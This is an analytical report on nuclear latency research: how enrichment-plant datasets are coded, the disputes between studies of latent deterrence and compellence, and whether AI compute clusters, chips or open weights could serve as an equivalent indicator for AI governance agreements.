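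### Aims, perceptions and preventive attack

Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, counts a programme as racing, or unrestrained, if the leadership has decided to build a bomb, the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and there is no intention to reverse course. His standard examples are the American Manhattan Project and Iraq's programme in the 1980s. A state that is only considering a bomb still counts as restrained.

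This definition describes what the latent state is doing, which may differ from what an attacker believes and acts on. Officials in the same government can disagree about another country's intentions, as Israeli officials have about Iran's. Fuhrmann acknowledges this problem, and it is partly why he regards his statistical results as secondary to his case studies.

Preventive attack is a real danger, since governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000, according to a database compiled by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a weapons programme gives other states a reason to settle their grievances by force before it is finished, and their statistical analysis supports this. But Fuhrmann and Tkach found no significant link between a target's pursuit of weapons and its risk of facing a dispute. The studies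 therefore conflict even about states that were seeking a bomb.

According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, having ENR plants can itself discourage a preventive attack. By the time a state has them, its facilities are usually spread over several sites, its engineers know how to rebuild, and bombing may release radioactive material. Israel could cripple Iraq's programme in 1981 by destroying one reactor, but Brazil's would be much harder to cripple because its nuclear facilities are spread across four states.

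Iran has since been a difficult test of latent deterrence. In April 2025 Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the technology for it, but that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build weapons. He warned that this belief weakened Iran's position and encouraged calls for an attack. Israel and the United States attacked Iran two months later.

Fuhrmann correctly identified the danger, but the attack on Iran is evidence against the idea that operating plants make a preventive strike not worth attempting. His argument that latent capacity is hard to destroy is better supported, since inspectors cannot say what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The case also shows how much the risk of attack depends on perception. Iran had reportedly halted its covert weapons programme in 2003, so a coder using Fuhrmann's definition might well have called it restrained in 2025, but the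 governments that attacked it did not see it that way.

More than a year after the strikes, Fuhrmann (2026) kept the same three conditions in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* and wrote that the path for states seeking leverage could be "rocky and uncertain". He still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan the best placed to succeed, because all three can make fissile material and few people think any of them is rushing to build a bomb.

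These three countries are also allies of the United States, which has promised to defend them. If nobody attacks Germany, it will be hard to tell how much its enrichment plant helped deter an attack. Latency is poor protection against a fast invasion. Fuhrmann thinks a state would have to be within days of a bomb to deter something like the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### Bargaining with the United States

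Latency may be more useful for getting concessions than for preventing attacks. Political scientists use the term *compellence* for pressure on another state to change what it is doing. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that several allies had used the prospect of a bomb to seek military help or other favours from Washington. Japan, for example, had bargained for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War.

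A state that bargains this way must convince the other side that it will move towards a bomb if it doesn't get what it wants, and that it will stop if it does. A state with almost no nuclear technology struggles to make the threat believable, while one with an advanced programme struggles to make the promise to stop believable, because others suspect that it will take the concessions and build the bomb anyway.

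Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, expects a middling level of latency to work best. He places this "sweet spot" around the point at which a state can produce fissile material, based on case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. Further progress brings diminishing returns because the state has to do more and more to prove its restraint. Volpe's 2023 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, reaches the same conclusion with West Germany and Iran in place of South Korea.

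South Korea shows the risks of trying too early. In the 1970s it tried to acquire a plutonium capability, partly to keep American forces from leaving, and sought a reprocessing plant from France. The United States strongly opposed the sale. Its ambassador in Seoul wanted to make clear that going ahead could damage South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States.

Mehta and Whitlark found that latent states were no more successful at compellence than other states. Volpe's argument suggests this may be because coding latency as yes or no groups together states in the sweet spot and states that have gone past it. But a handful of case studies cannot show how often using latency for compellence works, especially when the cases are states that chose to try it.

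Other American responses to latency are also mixed. Mehta and Whitlark found that latent states face more sanctions, while Mattiacci and colleagues found that the United States makes more cooperative overtures to states with open laboratory plants, but not to those with secret ones. These results would be consistent if the United States rewards states it hopes to keep from building weapons and punishes those it distrusts. Consistent with this, Fuhrmann found that after an ally with a restrained programme becomes latent, the number of American troops stationed there eventually rises.

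Volpe and Fuhrmann agree that the ability to make fissile material is the crucial step and that a state must be able to reassure others, but they disagree about what happens as a state gets closer to a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks being closer generally helps, provided the state shows restraint, for instance by complying with the NPT and avoiding work that has no civilian use. He found laboratory plants much less effective than larger ones.

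Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree partly because they study different things. A state practising deterrence asks a rival only to leave things as they are. A state practising compellence asks the rival to give something up, so the rival will want better assurances in return. But this doesn't explain the result for American troop deployments, which are a concession of sorts. Fuhrmann reports that the American commitment grows as an ally's latent capabilities mature. If that growth continued well past the first production of fissile material, it would be hard to reconcile with Volpe's diminishing returns.

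An ally can gain leverage by threatening to build a bomb only while the United States objects to its having one. Fuhrmann points out that Donald Trump has previously endorsed the idea of Japan acquiring nuclear weapons. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer expect anything from Washington in exchange for not building them.

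## What do the datasets miss, and could that change the findings?

Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants is the source of the latency coding in their own 2015 study, the 2023 study of hawkish and dovish leaders, and the 2024 article on personalist regimes. An error in the list could therefore affect all three. The harm would depend on which countries the error concerns and on whether researchers are studying latent states as targets or as challengers.

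### Plants missing from the list

Some plants may still be secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach reply that journalists have a fairly good record of exposing such plants, so any that remain hidden are probably recent. If so, their dataset is more likely to be missing plants from the 2000s than from the 1970s.

Omissions distort a test of deterrence when rival governments knew about a plant but public sources never mentioned it. The coders then enter 0 for a state whose rivals had reason to be careful. Omitting a plant that no other government knew about doesn't cause this problem, because an unknown plant cannot deter anyone and 0 is the right code.

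Suppose a study has 1,000 rows with a latent target, 6 percent of which have a dispute, and 10,000 rows with a non-latent target, 10 percent of which have one. Latency appears to cut the risk by 40 percent. The table shows how three invented errors would affect that figure:

| Error | Dispute rate, targets coded latent | Dispute rate, other targets | Apparent reduction | Reduction with correct codes |
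|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders miss 200 latent rows with a typical 6% risk | 6.0% | 9.9% | 40% | 40% |
| Coders miss 200 latent rows with a 30% risk | 6.0% | 10.4% | 42% | 0% |
| Coders add 500 rows for plants that rivals did not know about, with a 10% risk | 7.3% | 10.0% | 27% | 40% |

Missing a few typical latent states hardly changes the findings, because their rows are absorbed into a much larger group. But latency can appear to have a deterrent effect when it has none if the dataset misses a few dangerous latent states, because those still on the list are the peaceful ones. The error in the last row comes from hindsight, and it distorts the findings more than the first because the latent group is small.

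Even a perfectly hidden plant can affect how a challenger behaves, because a government knows about its own plants. If a hidden plant makes a government bolder, the disputes that government starts are counted in the non-latent group, and latency looks less emboldening than it is.

A researcher can test for these problems by recoding a suspected state as latent and rerunning the analysis. If recoding one country overturns the result, the result was already fragile.

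Searching only countries that had run a research reactor could also have left out plants. This restriction makes more sense for plutonium, which comes from reactors, than for uranium, which a country can enrich without ever running one. The resulting bias is the same as for any other missing plant, but it is probably close to zero because a country with no reactor experience would rarely attempt enrichment. A quick search of the trade press for enrichment in the remaining countries would largely settle whether any plants were missed.

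The foreign assistance column excludes unauthorised private sales, so a plant that a government built with smuggled equipment is marked "no" even if it depended on foreign firms. The plant still has its row, and the country still counts as latent. But a study of whether foreign help speeds up enrichment would count some plants that had help as having had none, and would understate the benefit. A separate column for private supplies would fix this.

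### Plants with several owners

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Germany and the Netherlands among the latent states that enrich uranium. Their enrichment plants belong to Urenco, a jointly owned company. Crediting each plant to its host country is reasonable because the host's police and army control the site, but a host that wanted a bomb would have to take the plant from its partners, who would notice at once. Coding each host as 1 for having an enrichment plant therefore probably overstates how easily it could use the plant for weapons.

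Including these jointly owned plants could bias a conflict study in either direction. If joint ownership makes a threat to build weapons less believable, including the plants makes any deterrent effect look weaker. But the hosts are mostly rich European countries with powerful allies, which few states would attack anyway. Unless the model fully adjusts for that, including the plants makes latency look more protective than it is. The second bias is probably larger, because western Europe has been so much safer than most regions.

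The dataset marks jointly owned plants, so researchers can remove them and check whether the result holds. There are only 20, and removing them doesn't change the coding of a country that also has its own plant.

### States that build a bomb

Fuhrmann and Tkach set a state's latency to 0 in the year it acquires nuclear weapons. On its own, this would group nuclear-armed states with states that have no nuclear technology. If nuclear weapons deter attacks, that group would look safer and latency less useful. They avoid this by including separate variables for nuclear weapons, so that the model compares latent states with other unarmed ones.

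The date of the first weapon is harder to handle. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the start and completion dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. If a coder dates a bomb five years too late, five years of ordinary nuclear deterrence are counted as an effect of latency. A date that is too early leaves out the last years before the bomb, when latency should have its strongest effects.

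Researchers disagree on how many states have had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach count ten, while Mattiacci and colleagues count thirteen, presumably adding Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory after the Soviet Union collapsed. Moving each date in the datasets a few years earlier and later would show how much the findings depend on the dates chosen.

### The years after 2012

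The dataset's end date does not bias the main conflict studies, which stop in 2000 or 2004, but it does limit what they can tell us about the present. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) built statistical models from one period at a time, tested how well they predicted events in other periods, and found that the factors that lead states to seek nuclear weapons have changed since 1945. The effects of latency may have changed too.

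The missing years include the 2025 attacks on Iran, which would be evidence against latent deterrence. A few attacks would barely change an average over many thousands of rows, but they could matter more in a study limited to serious conflicts.

Argentina's code might also change. The dataset gives no operating dates for the later plant at Pilcaniyeu, so Argentina scores 0 in 2012, but RSIS includes it among the countries enriching uranium in 2026. Extending the list would fix such cases, although the list is most likely to miss secret plants in recent years.

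### Latency in hindsight

If a plant opened in secret in 1985 and inspectors found it in 1991, the coders enter 1985 as its opening year. That date is right for estimating how soon the state could have built a bomb, but wrong for studying deterrence, because rivals who did not know about the plant had no reason to fear it.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains that deterrence works by changing how a challenger sees the costs and benefits of its choices. A state that wants to deter others therefore has a reason to show what it can do. In the early 2000s, before its first nuclear test, North Korea invited a group of Americans to see its plutonium plants. According to Fuhrmann, the hosts handed a glass jar of plutonium metal to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and officials told the visitors that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent.

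Iraq hid much more. Fuhrmann has no doubt that Iraq was trying very hard to build a bomb from 1981 to 1991. Other governments suspected this but underestimated its progress until inspectors arrived after the Gulf War. If a researcher codes Iraq as latent because of its secret plants, every dispute in which Iraq was the target counts as a failure of latent deterrence, even if the challenger didn't know what Iraq could do.

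Iraq's own leaders did know about the secret plants, so if the nuclear programme emboldened Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990, those plants belong in the analysis. Iraq should therefore be coded 1 as a challenger for that year, while its code as a target should reflect what each rival believed. Directed dyad-year data can hold both codes, because they already record the latency of challenger and target in separate columns.

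Hindsight dilutes any effect that known plants have, whether they deter or provoke, because the latent group then includes years in which other states didn't know about the plant and so didn't react to it. The last row of the table above shows this for deterrence. Hindsight is therefore a better explanation for studies that found no effect on targets than for Fuhrmann and Tkach's deterrence result, which it would normally have weakened.

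The same problem affects codes for weapons programmes, which researchers often use as control variables. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year a country's highest decision maker authorised it. Other governments may not have learned of that decision until long afterwards.

### A test using the secrecy column

Researchers can use the dataset's secrecy column to split the latency code in two, with one code for states with a known plant and another for states with only secret ones. If the usual theories are right, the results should look like this:

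| | State has a known plant | State has only secret plants |
|---|---|---|
| As a target, if latency deters | Fewer disputes | No change |
| As a challenger, if latency emboldens | Starts more disputes | Starts more disputes |

Secret plants would then work like a placebo in a drug trial. If states with truly secret plants also faced fewer disputes, deterrence could not be the reason. Something else latent states share, such as industrial strength, would better explain why they face fewer disputes, whether or not their plants are secret.

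The column needs correcting first, because a plant that started in secret stays coded as covert after it becomes known. Argentina's government announced its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in November 1983, and the dataset lists the plant as opening in 1987. The plant was publicly known for its entire operation, but the test would still count it as secret. Adding the year each covert plant became known would fix this, and newspaper archives would supply many of the dates.

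A plant can also be secret from the public but not from foreign governments. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* describes American policymakers who knew of the weapons programmes in North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were fully under way, but concluded that they had no strong means of stopping them. Mattiacci and colleagues found that the United States made fewer cooperative overtures to countries with secret plants, which suggests that it knew or suspected something, unless those countries differed in some other way that put it off.

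Governments' knowledge also varied over time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80 percent of those that could be checked were correct, but the assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s. A smaller country with fewer spies would presumably have done worse.

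The ideal dataset would therefore record what each rival believed about each latent state in each year. Bas and Coe (2016) provide some evidence that this would be worth the trouble. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, they find that a programme's progress and rivals' intelligence estimates of it explain most of what happened between states seeking the bomb and those that might have attacked them. Declassified estimates are incomplete and mostly American, but researchers could also use assessments that governments and institutes published at the time. Kaplow and Gartzke have already used published estimates of military strength to measure how uncertain outsiders were about it.

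Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom controlled for secrecy and IAEA safeguards in their 2023 study. With both held constant, their estimate of latency's effect describes a state whose plants are publicly known but not under safeguards, such as Argentina when it ran its Ezeiza laboratory around 1970. Few latent states fit that description today. Their estimate is therefore not directly comparable with Fuhrmann and Tkach's, which averages over all kinds of latent states.

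### Evidence from about thirty countries

Even if the coding were perfect, researchers would have only about thirty countries that have ever had an ENR plant, and those countries' codes rarely change. Argentina's code changes four times between 1968 and 2012 if any operating plant counts.

Fuhrmann and Tkach's margins of error account for dependence between rows for the same ordered pair in different years, but not between the many pairs that share a target. If Iraq was unusually likely to face disputes for some reason outside the model, every pair with Iraq as the target would be affected, yet each would still count as separate evidence. This probably makes the estimate look too certain, though it does not push it in a particular direction. The 2023 study calculated its margins of error by country, which is more cautious and could be one reason its result for targets was not significant.

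The fixed-effects test in the 2024 article is similarly limited, because it estimates the effect of latency only from pairs of countries in which at least one country's latency changed. The standard version for yes-or-no outcomes also drops every pair that never had a dispute, which is most of them. A few countries could therefore determine the result. Repeating the test with one latent country left out each time would show whether they do.

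### States that expect trouble

Governments that expect an attack have more reason to build enrichment plants. This *reverse causation* can make latency look more provocative, or less protective, than it is.

In her undergraduate thesis, *Reactive Latency*, McKinney (2019) found in many of her models that states with nuclear-armed neighbours were more likely to become latent. The association was similar for states whose neighbours had a commercial-scale ENR plant, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The 2024 article, by contrast, used a state's number of land borders as a rough measure of danger and found no significant link with latency. But the number of borders is a poor measure of danger, since by that measure Switzerland, with five, is in more danger than Japan, with none.

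Selection can also work the other way. Suppliers may prefer to sell sensitive technology to stable, friendly countries, and those countries would have had few disputes anyway. That would make latency look more protective than it is.

*Causes of Nuclear Latency* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines which characteristics are correlated with becoming latent, then uses 22 case studies to identify governments' main motives. Both could help with this problem. The correlations show what a conflict study should adjust for. The motives would let researchers look separately at states that built plants mainly for energy or prestige, because their later disputes are less likely to have caused their latency. But dividing 22 cases by motive leaves very small groups, and governments do not always reveal why they built a plant.

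### Can the models predict new cases?

A model can fit past cases well by matching their peculiarities. Researchers can check for this with an *out-of-sample test*, in which they estimate the model from some of the cases and use it to predict the rest.

In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell applied this test to 31 variables that earlier studies had used to explain why states seek nuclear weapons. He also ran the models with many combinations of variables and tried a machine-learning method that looks for complicated patterns. According to the summary in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023), no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

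Bell studied the causes of weapons programmes, so his results do not directly refute any finding about latency and conflict. But latency studies use similar data, and they cover fewer relevant countries than one would expect from their number of rows. Related research has been just as unsettled. Of 13 quantitative studies of whether the NPT limits proliferation, six found that it was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed or insignificant results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

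Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's criticism, and agree with him that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect, because the measure may be bad. For instance, researchers often use trade as a share of a country's economy to judge whether its leaders favour economic openness. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking economic policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so researchers using this measure would have misjudged him.

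Some historians, including Francis Gavin, would rather rely on documents than on statistics. A reply to Gavin on Good Authority, a political science website, argues that statistics can reveal broad patterns that nobody would see in a few famous cases. That is a good reason to count uneventful cases, but thirty countries is still a small sample. Montgomery and Sagan suggest combining the two approaches by studying the cases that a model gets badly wrong. Their example is the 1999 Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought although both had nuclear weapons.

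Researchers could run Bell's test on latency by estimating a conflict model with some countries left out, then checking whether the latency code improves the model's predictions for those countries. If it didn't, that would not settle whether latency deters disputes, because disputes are so rare that even a real deterrent effect might barely improve the predictions.

### Why do the two main studies disagree?

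Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latency deters, but Mehta and Whitlark found that it does not. The two teams measured latency differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach used a single yes-or-no code for any operating plant, while Mehta and Whitlark used "a dataset of latency measures". The Belfer Center's *The Hedge Between*, a notice for a talk on an earlier version of Mehta and Whitlark's study, describes the dataset as expanded.

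Their lists of latent states are nevertheless similar in length. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 countries, and Mehta and Whitlark's 2017 article mentions nearly thirty. Mattiacci and colleagues, whose team includes both Mehta and Whitlark, later adopted Fuhrmann and Tkach's figure. The teams are probably studying much the same countries, though they may disagree more about when each one was latent.

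The 2023 study used Fuhrmann and Tkach's list and, like them, counted any operating plant and included disputes of every kind, but it found no effect on targets. It differed mainly in using country-years, different control variables and a slightly longer period. The 2024 article kept the same basic latency code but went back to directed dyad-years, and the deterrent effect returned. Changing the design was therefore enough to make the effect disappear, even with the same list of plants.

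This suggests that the latency code explains the smaller part of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Tkach's study and Mehta and Whitlark's. The choice of outcome (Mehta and Whitlark looked only at violent disputes) and other differences in design probably explain more. Finding the exact shares would require rerunning the studies with one change at a time, covering the eight combinations of latency code, outcome and remaining design. Mehta and Whitlark have published their data, so other researchers could try this without collecting new information about nuclear plants.

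## Is there an AI counterpart to the enrichment plant?

No AI input has every property that made enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants a good indicator of nuclear latency. Large clusters of accelerators come closest, but the cluster size a state would need keeps changing because developers find ways to reach the same AI capability with less computation.

### What made ENR plants a good indicator

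A state that cannot buy or steal fissile material needs an enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant to build a bomb, and making the material is usually the hardest step. The plants are rare, and they stay in one place long enough for journalists and inspectors to find them.

Physics also fixes how much work a plant has to do. For a given concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste, turning natural uranium into a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes as many SWU now as it did in 1945. Better weapon designs need less uranium, but only to a point. A 1975 entry in the Nuclear Latency dataset therefore means much the same as a 2010 entry.

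### Testing the AI candidates

Training a leading AI model takes accelerators, factories to make them, electricity, skilled researchers and algorithms, which are the methods by which a model learns. The product is a set of trained weights, another name for the model's parameters. These are rough judgements of how each compares with an ENR plant:

| Candidate | Does a state need its own? | Is it the hardest step? | Are there few? | Does it stay in place? | Is the amount needed constant? |
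|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENR plant | Yes, unless it buys or steals fissile material | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large accelerator cluster | To train a leading model from scratch, unless it rents one | Often | Yes, at the largest sizes | The building does, but chips can move | No |
| Chip factory | No, most states import chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power supply | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes | No |
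| Skilled researchers | Yes, for now | Sometimes | Yes, at the frontier | No | No |
| Algorithms | No, many are public | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Trained weights | No, but they can replace most of the training | Not if someone else releases them | Few originals, unlimited copies | No | No |

Chip factories are only a partial match for the enrichment plant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But a state can import its chips, so a yes-or-no code for having an advanced factory would give Taiwan a 1 and countries whose data centres are full of Taiwanese chips a 0. Factories are a better guide to how well a state could replace or expand its stock of chips after its suppliers cut it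 off.

Electricity capacity does little to distinguish industrial countries, since they all have plenty of it. Jo and Gartzke's index gave a country a point for 200 megawatts of capacity. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs five times that, but even a gigawatt is a small part of a large country's supply. Electricity consumption is more useful for finding clusters, because a building that draws that much power is hard to hide.

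Skilled researchers are scarce at the frontier. Barnett argues that a government might struggle to recruit top people into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers can emigrate, and nobody has a good unit for counting them. Stephen Meyer had the same difficulty counting explosives experts. A count of researchers will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

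Governments have even less control over algorithms, because anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

Trained weights are also easy to copy. Those of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Weights resemble a stock of enriched uranium more than an enrichment plant, because they contain the results of work already done. But a developer who releases weights still has them, unlike a state that gives away uranium. Nobody has found a way to prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone.

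### Why large clusters come closest

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing hardware with uranium. They argue that governments can regulate it more easily than data, algorithms or people because it has four useful features:

- *Detectability*: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that needs a great deal of power and cooling.
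- *Excludability*: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- *Quantifiability*: inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- *Supply chain concentration*: a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips and of the machines that make them.

A dataset of clusters would benefit from all four. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, and the largest data centres draw far more. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, not many more than the 99 ENR plants running in 1987. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so most governments could not afford one.

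Clusters also have some of the same ambiguities as enrichment plants. A centrifuge hall can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a cluster can run existing models or train a forbidden one. Most AI computing goes into running models. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is running models or training them, and some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Sastry and colleagues conclude that owners would have to monitor and report the work for others to identify it, which raises privacy concerns.

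Chips are also easier to move than buildings. Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A researcher who counted only known data centres would miss any smuggled chips that ended up elsewhere. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding those already sold.

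### The amount of computing needed keeps falling

Better chips, like better centrifuges, let fewer machines do the same work. But better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed for a given capability. The comparison with ENR plants fails here, because the SWU needed for a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium does not fall every year.

Estimates vary widely for how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found algorithms becoming 2 to 6 times more efficient a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, comparing older models with newer ones that match their capability using less training compute. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable because there are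 so few data. An online analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates a reduction of about 60-fold a year.

Suppose a forbidden model takes 50,000 accelerators to train today. If the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, these are the numbers needed later:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
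|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 50,000 | 16,667 | 5,556 | 1,852 |
| 10-fold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 60-fold | 50,000 | 833 | 14 | 1 |

After three years, a violator would still need a sizeable data centre at the slowest rate, but only one accelerator at the fastest. Nobody has shown that a 60-fold fall could continue for three years, but even at the rate in the middle row, a list of today's large clusters would be a poor guide by 2028.

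The high estimates mostly describe catching up with a capability someone else has already reached. A developer in that position can use published methods and train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called *distillation*. The 60-fold figure also leaves out many proprietary models, because outsiders lack good estimates of the compute their developers used. Its author expects this to make the figure too low.

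The catch-up rate therefore applies best to an agreement that forbids copying an existing system. If the agreement forbids something nobody has built, a violator would have less to learn from, and the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

Small clusters may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested several improvements separately and found that their combined effect depends on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put algorithmic progress over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the paper suggests progress could be as low as 20-fold over the decade, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

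That is only limited reassurance for a treaty, because the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, ten billion times more than 10^16. The paper's more relevant finding here is that, at the scale of training used in 2023, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If progress comes in jumps like these, an average yearly rate could look reassuring until a single discovery suddenly cut the number of chips a violator needed.

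### Cheaper to run is different from cheaper to train

A better-known figure measures how fast the cost of running models is falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

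Neither figure shows how much computing power a state would need to train a model. Prices also depend on chips, competition and profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

Developers can lower running costs by spending more on training. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, and training it on more data can make up for some of the difference in size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent language models were trained on 20 times more data per parameter than researchers in 2022 thought made the best use of training compute. A state that copied this approach would need more than the minimum training compute for a given capability, but would save money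 whenever it ran the model.

An index that used the 13-fold figure for training would therefore measure the wrong thing. The price of running a model limits how many copies a state can afford to use after a breakout, but it is a much weaker indicator of how soon the state could have the first one.

### Downloading a model instead of training one

A state can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (the most common type of accelerator), but a cluster of only a few can run it. The state can then adapt the model by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of additional training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that for the initial training. If the original run took 100 days, fine-tuning at 1 percent would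 take one day on the same cluster, or 100 days on a cluster one-hundredth the size.

How useful this is depends on how good the downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open-weight model's gap as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any entry for it needs a date.

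Other tests give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months for general capability between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model matched proprietary models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months for an earlier model from the same series, down from six to ten months for previous releases. The online comparison *how far behind are open models* found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the longer gaps may be more realistic.

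All these estimates compare open-weight models with proprietary ones that the public can use. Companies may have had stronger models in private for some time, as Raschka points out, so open-weight models could be further behind the real frontier.

Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short compared with the two years of warning a cautious government might want. Fine-tuning alone may not take a downloaded model past the frontier. But if an agreement banned systems only slightly better than today's, a violator that started from open weights would have much less to do.

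Open weights become available to every state on the same day, so a yes-or-no variable for access to them would be 1 for nearly every country. Open weights can lower the number of chips that all states would need to break out, but the variable cannot show which of two states could do so sooner. Jo and Gartzke's measure of nuclear knowledge had the same flaw, since it depended only on the year.

The exceptions are weights that a developer keeps secret. A government could seize the weights of a company on its own territory, or its spies could steal a rival's. Researchers would therefore need to locate secret models as well as clusters, and few companies will publish that information.

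### Rented clusters and split training runs

A state without a large cluster can rent one, as most AI developers already do from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both the host state and the customer could use the same cluster to break out. The host government can seize the building, much as the Netherlands could in principle seize the enrichment plant on its soil, but the provider can cut off the customer as soon as it suspects something.

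That makes rented capacity less useful for a long breakout than a state's own chips. Rented capacity is more worrying if training takes only a few weeks, because the provider may not notice in time. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research on cloud companies as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of rules. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, included a reporting requirement for very large training runs by foreign customers. Such records would help researchers credit rented capacity to the right country.

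A violator could also divide a training run among several sites. Accelerators in one run have to exchange results as they work, so developers usually keep them close together, but newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that these methods make it easier to split a run among several cloud companies so that no one company sees all of it. The companies might detect this if they shared information, but the paper says detection would probably be difficult.

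Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the size threshold for monitoring. A lower threshold would be more intrusive and require tracking many more sites.

An index could most simply estimate all the accelerators a state can use, not only those in large clusters, because splitting up a training run hides the chips but does not reduce the number needed. Researchers could then set their own size threshold, as they can with Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants.

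### Computing after the initial training

The compute used in initial training is becoming a less complete guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a model afterwards with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good answers. They can also use more compute when running the model, known as *inference scaling*, by letting it work longer on each problem or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best.

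*Beyond Training* (2026) describes inference scaling as a way to reach frontier capabilities without additional training compute. A state could therefore train a model just below a legal limit and make up the difference by running it longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of compute meant to indicate performance.

This weakens a legal limit on training more than it weakens a count of chips, because running a model for longer also takes chips. Barnett notes that if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, it may happen only at sites that governments already monitor. A state with many accelerators would also have an advantage over one with few, even if both had downloaded the same weights.

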